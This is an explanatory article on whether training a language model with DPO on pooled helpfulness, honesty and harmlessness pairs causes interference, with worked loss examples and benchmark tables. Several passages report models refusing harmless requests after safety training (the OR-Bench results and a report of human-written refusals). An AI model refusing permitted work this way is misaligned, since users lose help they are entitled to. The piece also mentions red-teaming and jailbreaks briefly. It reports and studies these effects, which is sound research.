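# Joint versus single-objective direct preference optimisation: does training on several objectives at once hurt or help each one?

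## Direct preference optimisation and the three objectives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A person or another AI model has marked the chosen answer as the better of the two. Developers run DPO late in training, after the model has learnt to continue text and has practised imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning), to shape how it responds to users.

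An objective is one quality used to judge which answer in a pair is better, and the usual three are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs for each. In one helpfulness pair, both answers explain how to repair a spreadsheet formula, but only one repair works. In one honesty pair, the user asks about an obscure battle, and one answer makes up a date while the other admits that the date is uncertain. In one harmlessness pair, the user wants to get into a neighbour's email account, and one answer helps while the other declines.

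The team can shuffle all 30,000 pairs together and run DPO once, or it can run DPO separately on each objective's pairs, from the same starting model, and get three specialised models. The pooled run is simpler and produces a single model that the team can release. But training on the harmlessness pairs might make that model refuse requests it ought to answer, and training on the honesty pairs might make it hedge when the user wanted a plain instruction. The objectives might also help one another, since a made-up date is both dishonest and unhelpful. Interference occurs when the pooled model does worse on an objective than the model trained only on that objective's pairs.

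### From a preference pair to a loss

DPO rests on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical quality, its reward, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model therefore allows for labellers who are inconsistent when two responses are close, but not for labellers who change their criteria from one pair to the next, which is roughly what happens when a team pools several objectives.

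The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses Bradley-Terry in two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict the labels. Then they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. (β is the strength of the penalty.) Turn that equation round and it gives the reward in terms of the model:

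reward = β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels, which is lucky, because computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. What is left is a formula for the probability of each label that contains nothing but the language model and its starting point. DPO then adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as it can. For one pair the loss is

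loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

The policy, π, is the model being trained, and π(chosen) is the probability it gives to the whole chosen answer, given the prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Each log-ratio therefore measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The bracket subtracts the rejected answer's log-ratio from the chosen answer's, and multiplying the result by β gives the reward margin, which many experiments report. The outer −log σ turns the margin into a penalty that shrinks as the margin grows.

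This example uses one pair of answers, with invented numbers and β = 0.1. At the start, the model assigns a natural log-probability of −42 to the chosen answer and −40 to the rejected one, which makes the rejected answer about seven times as likely. The rows below show three possible later states for this pair.

| State of the policy | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Reward margin | Loss |
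|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (equal to the reference) | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A little training | −41.5 | −40.5 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| More training | −38 | −45 | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| More training, another outcome | −44 | −51 | 0.9 | 0.341 |

In the third row the chosen answer has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 5. The difference is 9, the margin is 0.9, and σ(0.9) is 0.711, so the loss, which is the negative logarithm of 0.711, is 0.341. The second row already has a positive margin although the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, because a positive margin means only that the gap has moved in favour of the chosen answer since the start. The fourth row has the same loss as the third, although the chosen answer has become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap.

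If β is raised to 0.5, the same movement of 9 gives a margin of 4.5 and a loss of about 0.01, so further training on that pair has little effect. A larger β therefore lets the model fit the labels while staying closer to where it began. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient weights each pair by σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.29 once the margin reaches 0.9, and close to 1 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong. They found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

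A DPO model is therefore also an implicit reward model. Anyone with the trained model and its reference can score an answer by computing β × log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that scores of this form can express any reward consistent with Bradley-Terry, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the ranking. But each answer gets only one score, so a model trained on a pool of three objectives has to combine whatever it learns about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single number.

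### What the labels measure

The terms helpful, honest and harmless come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) used them to define an aligned AI. In their definition, a helpful assistant makes a clear and efficient attempt at the task, unless the task is harmful, and asks for missing details. An honest assistant gives accurate information, does not misstate its own abilities, and is as accurate as it claims to be, for example by being right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, refuses to aid dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues called the criteria subtle and ambiguous, and expected them to clash when a user wants help with something harmful.

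DPO never sees these definitions. It sees which answer a labeller picked, so for the purposes of an experiment an objective is whatever the labelling procedure rewarded. Four public datasets show how far procedures can differ:

- HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness;
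- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models to provoke one of 19 kinds of harm;
- UltraFeedback, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, with 63,967 prompts and four answers to each, drawn from a pool of 17 models;
- HelpSteer2, from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, with 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and two answers to each.

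| Dataset | Who labels | What they judge | Same prompts and answers for every objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The more helpful and honest answer; in other chats, the more harmful answer | No |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators who see GPT-4's suggestions | The more helpful answer and, separately, the more harmless one | Yes |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5 | Yes |
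| HelpSteer2 | At least three people per answer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4 | Yes |

PKU-SafeRLHF uses "helpfulness" in the sense furthest from its everyday meaning. Its annotators ranked answers first by accuracy, and also by how much relevant information they gave, how concise they were and how well they followed the instruction. They judged safety separately, so a fuller and more accurate answer to a criminal request counts as *more* helpful, which Askell and colleagues had ruled out. In one pair that Ji and colleagues print, both answers assist with a request to break into a government computer system, and the annotators marked one as more helpful and the other as less harmful. The same answer can also get both labels when the request is bad. When a user asked how to bribe an official, one answer obliged and the other warned that bribery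 is illegal and suggested a lawyer. The annotators marked the warning as both more helpful and less harmful.

In HelpSteer2, by contrast, helpfulness ratings correlate strongly with correctness ratings (0.94) and hardly at all with verbosity ratings (0.06). Training on helpfulness and correctness from this dataset as two objectives would therefore be almost the same as training on one of them alone.

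Harmlessness is also judged by comparison, so the chosen reply may still be harmful. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and to pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. Harmlessness training then treats the other reply as the chosen one. The conversation continued from the worker's pick, so these chats drift towards harm, while the helpfulness chats drift towards better answers. Bai and colleagues came to think that this asymmetry had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to collect the data differently. If so, part of the conflict between the two objectives in HH-RLHF comes from how the data was collected.

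Honesty has the weakest labels. HH-RLHF has no honesty set at all. The instructions for the helpfulness chats told workers that lying isn't helpful, but Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web links that led nowhere. A reward model trained on the resulting labels strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong account of how American presidential elections work to a reply that admitted ignorance. (Anthropic's researchers had written both replies as a test, so neither was typical of what the reward model had seen in training.)

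UltraFeedback has an honesty score, which rates whether the confidence expressed in an answer fits the model's knowledge, and a separate truthfulness score for factual accuracy. GPT-4 assigns both, so the honesty label is one model's estimate of how well another is calibrated. To get varied answers, Cui and colleagues gave the answering models different instructions, and one of the honesty instructions told them to use phrases such as "I guess" and "perhaps". A model trained on the honesty scores could learn calibration from such answers, or it could learn to sound unsure. Askell and colleagues also hoped that models would report their own internal states truthfully, but none of the four datasets has a label for this.

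The labels are also noisy, to different degrees. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82% of the time. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, HelpSteer2's raters reached 0.79 for helpfulness but 0.43 for coherence. Noise hurts both single-objective and pooled models, so it does not by itself make the objectives appear to interfere, but it does make small differences between the two kinds of model hard to trust.

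The last column of the table shows whether two objectives share their prompts and answers, which determines what kind of conflict is possible. In PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, every answer has several judgements, so two objectives can rank the same pair in opposite orders. This is rarely possible in HH-RLHF. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) checked its basic helpful and harmless subsets and found that under 1% of prompts overlapped and that no pair appeared with its label reversed. If training on those harmlessness pairs makes a model less helpful, the loss comes from carrying over what it learned on one kind of prompt to another, rather than from contradictory labels for the same answers.

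UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 contain scores, so researchers have to construct preference pairs by choosing an attribute and pairing a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The attributes they choose can be quite different from the usual three objectives. Bhandari and colleagues, for example, used instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback, and verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2.

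### One run or several

Joint training is one DPO run on the pooled pairs of several objectives. Its baseline is a single-objective model, trained from the same starting model on the pairs of one objective only. Some teams combine the objectives in the labels instead, which, unlike pooling pairs, settles the trade-off before training starts. Cui and colleagues averaged UltraFeedback's four scores to train one of their reward models, and PKU-SafeRLHF includes a second set of labels for which annotators weighed helpfulness against harmlessness themselves.

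Sequential training runs DPO on one objective and then on another, starting the second run from the model that the first produced. Bhandari and colleagues also used that model as π_ref in the second run, so the training penalised drift from the model's state after the first objective rather than from the original model. For evaluation, they used the original model as the reference so that margins from different stages were on the same scale. Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training.

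Bhandari and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This takes far less memory than training the whole model, and researchers can store, compare or swap the added weights, which are called an adapter.

Developers publish little about their preference data, so it is hard to tell how often they pool data for different objectives. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that Meta reported using over a million comparisons for Llama 2 and ten million training examples for Llama 3, but gave no further detail. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe for a small model of 1.9 billion parameters from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. Its DPO stage targeted writing, instruction-following and safety. The team trained on more than 100,000 pairs for one pass,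 with β at 0.1. They give one set of training settings for the whole stage, which suggests a single pooled run, though they do not say so outright. The models they compare theirs with date from 2023 and 2024, so the recipe may be older than the report. One small model is thin evidence of industry practice, but this team appears to have pooled as a matter of routine, without feeling the need to defend the decision.

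For the safety pairs, Li and colleagues first considered refusals written by people as the chosen answers. The model assigned these low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget things it had known. They switched to refusals that the model had produced under a special instruction, and report that these side effects did not occur. The objective was the same in both cases, so a loss of helpfulness after a team adds safety data may have more to do with who wrote the chosen answers than with safety as such. An experiment that varies only the objective will not detect this effect.

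Their evaluation cannot show whether pooling hurt any objective. On an in-house test of more than 300 prompts, the model did better after DPO than before at writing and open-ended questions, slightly better at following instructions, and about the same on knowledge and reasoning. The test had no safety category, and comparing the model before and after DPO does not show how well it would have done if trained on the writing pairs alone.

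## What counts as interference, and what the pooled loss learns

Researchers can compare a jointly trained model with three baselines: the model it started from, a single-objective model trained on the same pairs for that objective, and a single-objective model trained on the same total number of pairs. Readers can easily mistake a result against one baseline for a result against another.

Suppose a team has 3,000 preference pairs for each of three objectives: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It trains a joint model on all 9,000 pairs and measures how often judges prefer that model's answers to everyday requests over the starting model's. The team also trains two models on helpfulness alone, one on the original 3,000 pairs and the other on 9,000, after buying labels for 6,000 more. The win rates below are invented.

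| Model | Helpfulness pairs | Other pairs | Win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Helpfulness only, same helpfulness pairs | 3,000 | 0 | 60% |
| Joint | 3,000 | 6,000 | 61% |
| Helpfulness only, same total | 9,000 | 0 | 66% |

The five-point gap in helpfulness between the last two rows is due to dilution. The 9,000-pair model does better because it saw three times as many helpfulness pairs as the joint model. The team can't tell this from those two rows alone, but the model trained on only the same 3,000 helpfulness pairs does no better than the joint model, so the other 6,000 pairs, on honesty and harmlessness, did no harm.

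If the joint model had reached only 56%, it would still have beaten the starting model comfortably, and a before-and-after test would have looked like a success. But it would have trailed the 9,000-pair model by ten points, six from dilution (66 against 60) and four from interference (60 against 56). All ten points matter to a team deciding which labels to buy, while only the four from interference matter to a team that already owns the pairs and is deciding whether to pool them.

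Research on machine translation settled on the same definition some years ago. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared a model trained to translate between many languages with a model trained on one language pair only, and scored the difference as

interference score = (loss of single-pair model − loss of joint model) / loss of single-pair model

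A negative score means that the joint model is worse. In preference training, the starting model is still a common baseline. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) counted two objectives as jointly satisfied when one model improved on the starting model at both. In one run, the helpfulness score rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and the correctness score from 0.636 to 0.706. That is a Pareto improvement on the starting model, but it does not rule out interference.

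### Steps, datasets and seeds

Even with the right baseline, the two models can differ in more than their objectives. With 30 pairs per batch, one pass through the data takes 100 updates for the 3,000-pair model and 300 for the joint model, so the joint model may drift further from the reference simply because it trained for longer. Equalising the updates creates a different problem, because either the joint model trains on only about 1,000 of its helpfulness pairs or the single-objective model trains on all of its pairs three times.

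Extra passes over the same data do not replace new data. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, found that DPO results improved as the number of distinct prompts grew. Adding answer pairs for the same prompts brought no significant gain, and scores on tests of reading, arithmetic and chat fell slightly. This suggests that dilution is a real effect, at least when the extra pairs would have brought new prompts.

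More data can also hurt. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of open models, found that performance peaked at different amounts of preference training for different tasks and fell beyond the peak. If helpfulness peaks at 5,000 pairs, the 9,000-pair model in the example has trained past the peak, and the joint model could beat it even if the honesty and harmlessness data didn't help. Choosing each model's best checkpoint on validation data, as Shaham and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

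The datasets may differ as well. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of five open DPO datasets, reports that no earlier systematic comparison had kept the training procedure fixed across datasets. Comparing a joint model from one publication with a single-objective model from another is therefore risky. The quality of the chosen answers is a particular worry, because Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changes to the rejected answers made little difference. If a stronger model wrote the chosen answers in the harmlessness set, adding that set could raise helpfulness scores because the writing is better, and this would look like positive transfer between objectives.

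Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models, because the seed determines the order of the pairs and the initial values of any added weights. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once and calculated 95% intervals by resampling their test prompts, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. A one-point advantage like the joint model's in the table would mean little without several runs of each model.

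### When two objectives label the same pair

Some interference would remain in a perfect experiment, because the pooled loss itself requires it. Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Helpfulness labellers prefer A with probability p₁, harmlessness labellers prefer A with probability p₂, and the pool contains equal numbers of both kinds of label. Let m be the model's reward margin for A over B. The expected DPO loss on the helpfulness labels is

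−[ p₁ × log σ(m) + (1 − p₁) × log σ(−m) ]

and the loss on the harmlessness labels is the same with p₂. Both contain the same m, since the model has only one margin for this pair. Their average is therefore

pooled loss = −[ p × log σ(m) + (1 − p) × log σ(−m) ], where p = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The slope of this curve with respect to m is σ(m) − p. The loss is at its lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

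σ(m) = p, or m = log( p / (1 − p) )

So a model that can choose any margin fits the average of the two preference probabilities. If the objectives have unequal numbers of labels, p becomes an average weighted by each objective's share of the pool, even if nobody intended that weighting.

Let helpfulness labellers choose A 90% of the time and harmlessness labellers 20% of the time.

| Training target | Probability of preferring A | Margin for A over B |
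|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Pooled labels, equal numbers | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Equal weighting of the two rewards | 0.60 | 0.41 |

On the helpfulness labels, the pooled model has an expected loss of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the helpfulness model and 0.69 for the model before training. On the harmlessness labels, its loss is 0.76, which is worse than before training. On each objective, the pooled model does worse than the model trained on that objective alone, and neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind would change that.

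The last row shows the result of averaging the rewards instead of pooling. Under Bradley-Terry, 90% corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20 and 20% to one of −1.39. Their average is 0.41, about twice the pooled margin. The model's probabilities depend on the margin divided by β, so a small β magnifies this gap. At β = 0.1, pooling multiplies the starting odds of A over B by about 7, while averaging the rewards multiplies them by about 58.

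The two compromises differ because pooling averages probabilities, after the logistic function has converted the reward differences, and a probability can't go above 1 however strong the preference. Raising a preference from 90% to 99% more than doubles the reward difference, from 2.20 to 4.60, but adds only 0.045 to the average of two probabilities. Strong preferences therefore have less influence under pooling, and with three objectives this can change which response is favoured. If honesty labellers choose A 99% of the time and the other two groups choose it 20% of the time each, the average reward difference favours A by 0.61, while the pooled margin is −0.15 and favours B.

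If the two objectives are fully opposed, say at 90% and 10%, both methods give a margin of zero. The same happens when a dataset labels each pair once per objective and the two labels disagree, because the pair then enters the pool twice, once with each answer preferred. The gradients from the two copies cancel at the start of training, and if other pairs later move the margin away from zero, the two copies together pull it back. How often the labels disagree varies widely between datasets.

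The formula for m is exact for prompts with two answers. With three or more, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Averaged probabilities generally don't satisfy this, so the model can only fit them approximately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the objective behind each label as "hidden context", information that influenced the labeller but that the model never receives. One example they give is the pooled helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF. They proved that the best Bradley-Terry fit to such labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives on average.

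*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO. Its analysis is about types of people rather than objectives, but the algebra is the same. In one example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average reward than medium ones, but DPO ranks medium summaries first because they win slightly more than half of their comparisons with each of the others.

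Borda count also depends on which answers the pairs contain. In another of their examples, with two groups and three answers, raising the third answer's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an older defect, which is that Borda count can fail to choose an option that would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote.

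Pooling the labels may do only modest harm in practice. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who preferred different text lengths, relabelled each HH-RLHF pair with the preference of one type chosen at random, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the result with LoRA. Averaged over five seeds, the DPO model ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. A model trained with a corrected loss, on labels that all three types agreed on, reached 71.7%. Some of that gain of about four points may have come from the consensus labels being less noisy. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels reached 89.6%, so the mixing did not cause most of the DPO model's errors.

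### When each objective has its own prompts

The calculation changes completely if helpfulness labels cover one set of prompts and harmlessness labels cover another. The pooled loss is then a sum of two separate parts:

pooled loss = ½ × (loss on helpfulness prompts) + ½ × (loss on harmlessness prompts)

A fully flexible model can set its margins on the helpfulness prompts without changing its margins on the harmlessness prompts. It can therefore minimise both parts of the loss at once, matching the helpfulness model on the helpfulness prompts and the harmlessness model on the harmlessness prompts. Changing the loss weights from ½ and ½ to 0.9 and 0.1 does not change this optimum. Since the loss imposes no trade-off, if a joint model does worse in practice, the interference must come from shared model weights or from how the model generalises to new prompts.

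*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise version of this argument for linear networks in which several tasks share one layer and each task has its own output layer. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task reaches its own best loss at the same time, whatever the weighting. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity, and minimising a weighted sum of the losses cannot reach some balanced compromises, whatever the weights. Hu and colleagues note that the first result also holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. The analogy with DPO is loose, however, because a language model has no separate output layer for each objective and has to infer from the prompt how to behave.

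The basic helpful and harmless subsets of HH-RLHF rarely share a prompt, so the dataset is close to the case of separate prompts. This makes it a weaker example of hidden context, because one can often tell from the prompt which criterion the labeller used. For example, a request for a pasta recipe comes from the helpfulness chats and an insult from the red-teaming chats. The criterion stays hidden only for prompts that could have come from either side. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, many of which work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness.

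### Limited capacity and missing answers

The argument for separate prompts assumes that the model has unlimited capacity and so can set every margin independently. Real models can't do this because they have far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompts and answers, and LoRA trains even fewer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that such a model learns the closest fit it can to the true rewards, with each comparison weighted by its number of pairs. The mix of pairs therefore affects the result even when no two labels contradict each other.

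Their smallest example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second answer is best. The model starts with equal probabilities and has one adjustable number, which makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, or the reverse. Nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third. The labels correctly favour the first, so training raises its probability, and the second answer's probability falls because the model has no other way to fit the data. If β is 10 and the remaining comparisons are too few to matter, the probabilities go from a third each to 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The best answer is now the least likely, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.97.

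Every label in that example is consistent with a single reward. If the numerous pairs came from a harmlessness set and the few others from a helpfulness set, an observer would see harmlessness training damage helpfulness and might suspect that the two objectives conflict. The real cause would be that the model can't adjust one answer without adjusting another. However, a network with billions of weights is much less constrained than this one-weight model, and the proof relies on an approximation that holds when β is large and the model stays near its starting point.

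Translation research gives some idea of how much capacity a model needs to avoid interference. When one language had 15 million sentence pairs, a fifth of the training data, Shaham and colleagues found severe interference in models of 11 and 44 million parameters and none at 176 million. At about 705 million, training on the other languages clearly helped. Language similarity made surprisingly little difference. By the standard of these results, a model with billions of parameters and a few tens of thousands of preference pairs should have more than enough capacity. But each translation example carried a tag that identified the task by naming the target language, whereas pooled DPO pairs normally have no tag for the objective.

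The other assumption is full coverage, meaning that the pairs include every prompt and answer that matters. DPO constrains only the answers it compares. Pan and colleagues proved that if a good answer never appears in the pairs, the loss leaves its probability unchanged. In a real network, shared weights do change the probability of such answers, but the loss doesn't control the direction. For example, if a harmlessness set contains no innocent questions about kitchen knives, models that fit the set equally well could either answer such a question or refuse. Most evaluations use new prompts, so they measure almost entirely behaviour that the loss doesn't control.

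Coverage also fails in a more ordinary way, because the derivation used preference probabilities such as 0.9, but many datasets record only one label per objective for each pair. Taken literally, a single label is a probability of 1, and a fully flexible model would push the margin towards infinity. A trained model reaches a probability near 0.9 only because it generalises across similar pairs or because training stops early. The pooled optimum therefore indicates which way training pushes the margins, but their actual size depends on the details of the run.

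### Multi-Objective DPO

Shirali and colleagues also proved that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels. Developers who pool objectives usually know which dataset each pair came from, but they lose that information when they shuffle the pairs together.

Multi-Objective DPO keeps it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, began with the result they wanted, a model that is optimal for a weighted sum of rewards:

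target reward = w × (helpfulness reward) + (1 − w) × (harmlessness reward)

As in ordinary DPO, the optimal model's log-ratios express this target, so its margin m for A over B equals the difference in target reward. Rearranging gives the difference in helpfulness reward alone:

helpfulness difference = (1/w) × [ m − (1 − w) × (harmlessness difference) ]

Bradley-Terry says that the helpfulness labels depend on exactly this quantity. Zhou and colleagues therefore put it inside the DPO loss:

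loss = −log σ( (1/w) × [ m − (1 − w) × (harmlessness difference) ] )

Here m is the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one, and the harmlessness difference is the chosen answer's harmlessness reward minus the rejected answer's. The subtracted part is the margin term. The first stage trains a harmlessness reward model on the harmlessness pairs. This can be a DPO model, read as an implicit reward model. The second stage trains the final model on the helpfulness pairs only, using the reward model to compute each pair's margin term. Changing w requires retraining the final model but not the reward model.

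In the earlier example, with w at 0.5, the harmlessness difference is −1.39 and the helpfulness labels imply a difference of 2.20. The loss is lowest when (1/0.5) × [ m + 0.5 × 1.39 ] = 2.20, which gives m = 0.41. This is the equally weighted average of the two reward differences, whereas pooling gave 0.20. The results differ because this method adds the rewards before applying the logistic function, while pooling averages the probabilities the function produces.

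This doesn't make the weighting neutral. Under Bradley-Terry, the size of a reward depends on how consistently labellers agree, so an objective with more consistent labels gets larger rewards and more influence at the same w. The harmlessness reward model must also give sensible scores to answers from the helpfulness set, and if the two sets have different prompts, its training data may include nothing like those answers.

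Zhou and colleagues tested Multi-Objective DPO against pooling in 2023, with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that was small even then. They took 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and used two published reward models to relabel the pairs and later to score the trained models. For the pooled baseline, they ran DPO on both sets of labels at once and weighted the two losses by 1 − w and w, which is equivalent in expectation to changing the mix of the pool. They trained models at six weightings, from harmlessness only to helpfulness only. Multi-Objective DPO gave consistently better combinations of the two scores at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

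Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to learning one objective at a time, because the pooled runs learned from two noisy sets of labels together. The different targets could also explain it. On pairs where the objectives disagree, pooling sets smaller target margins, as in the example, and a model that moves less from its starting point will tend to gain less on either score. They reported the distance from the starting model for their own method and for a reinforcement-learning baseline, but not for the pooled models, so their results can't show whether the pooled models traded off the objectives less well or simply moved less.

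## Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness trained together

Zhou and colleagues pooled helpfulness and harmlessness but left out honesty. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained each of two language models on all three objectives together and on each one alone. The paper mainly tests whether merging specialised models works better than mixing their data, but its scores can also be used to compare a mixed-data model with three single-objective models. Compared with single-objective training, mixing barely lowered one language model's scores, but it lowered the other's by about three points on honesty and four on safety.

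### Ten datasets, two models, eleven tests

Yang and colleagues sorted ten public preference datasets into five groups, according to what the labels reward.

| Group | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer, Py-DPO, Distilabel-Orca, Distilabel-Capybara |
| Honesty | Truthy-DPO, GRATH |
| Harmlessness | UltraSafety |
| Helpfulness and honesty | UltraFeedback |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF, Nectar |

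Yang and colleagues ran DPO separately on each group, once starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and once from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers describe them as aligned, so the experiment measures what further preference training adds. They updated all the weights in one pass through the data, in batches of 128 pairs. For each group, they tried two learning rates and values of β between 0.1 and 2, and kept the best model.

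For the simplest mixture, which they call heuristic, they drew on all ten datasets and tried ratios of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data of 1:5, 1:10 and 1:20. They reported the ratio with the best average score, usually 1:10, so most of the mixture was probably helpfulness data.

Eight of the eleven tests count towards helpfulness. Two test mathematics (MATH and GSM8K), three test knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU) and two test coding (MBPP-Plus and HumanEval-Plus). In the eighth, MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the model's answers to 80 open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

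HaluEval-Wild is the only test of honesty. GPT-4 checks the model's answers to 500 prompts for made-up content, and the score is the percentage of answers without any. SaladBench measures safety with 1,817 prompts, and a classifier decides whether each answer is safe. OR-Bench measures over-refusal with 1,319 harmless requests that an overcautious model might decline, and GPT-4o decides whether the model answered or refused. Higher scores are better on all three tests, so an OR-Bench score of 27 means the model answered 27% of the harmless requests.

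| Model | Helpfulness (average of 8) | Honesty (HaluEval-Wild) | Safety (SaladBench) | Harmless requests answered (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, start | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
| Llama-3, helpfulness only | 59.64 | 55.00 | 89.83 | 42.06 |
| Llama-3, honesty only | 58.98 | 54.67 | 92.18 | 21.95 |
| Llama-3, harmlessness only | 58.82 | 53.33 | 92.36 | 27.92 |
| Llama-3, heuristic mixture | 59.68 | 54.67 | 92.06 | 35.36 |
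| Mistral, start | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Mistral, helpfulness only | 42.48 | 60.60 | 74.84 | 80.67 |
| Mistral, honesty only | 40.58 | 65.20 | 83.98 | 60.82 |
| Mistral, harmlessness only | 41.90 | 59.00 | 85.43 | 69.54 |
| Mistral, heuristic mixture | 41.67 | 62.00 | 81.13 | 72.97 |

On Llama-3, the jointly trained model performs about as well as each single-objective model on that model's own objective. It scores 59.68 on helpfulness, against 59.64 for the helpfulness model, and ties with the honesty model on honesty. On safety it is 0.3 points behind the harmlessness model, a difference of five or six answers, but it answers 7 percentage points more of the harmless requests than that model does.

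On Mistral, the model trained on the mixture scores 0.8 points lower than the helpfulness model on helpfulness, 3.2 lower than the honesty model on honesty and 4.3 lower than the harmlessness model on safety. Its answer rate on harmless requests is 3.4 points higher than the harmlessness model's. It is no better than the starting model at helpfulness or honesty, whereas training on the honesty data alone improves honesty by three points.

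The Mistral mixture scores close to the plain average of the three specialists. It scored 41.7 for helpfulness (average 41.7), 62.0 for honesty (61.6), 81.1 for safety (81.4) and 73.0 on OR-Bench (70.3). That looks like a compromise, with part of the gain on each objective lost. The Llama-3 mixture is above the corresponding average on all four, but only the gap on OR-Bench (35.4 against 30.6) is large. With so few models, the Mistral match could be a coincidence, particularly since the mixture contained much more helpfulness data than anything else.

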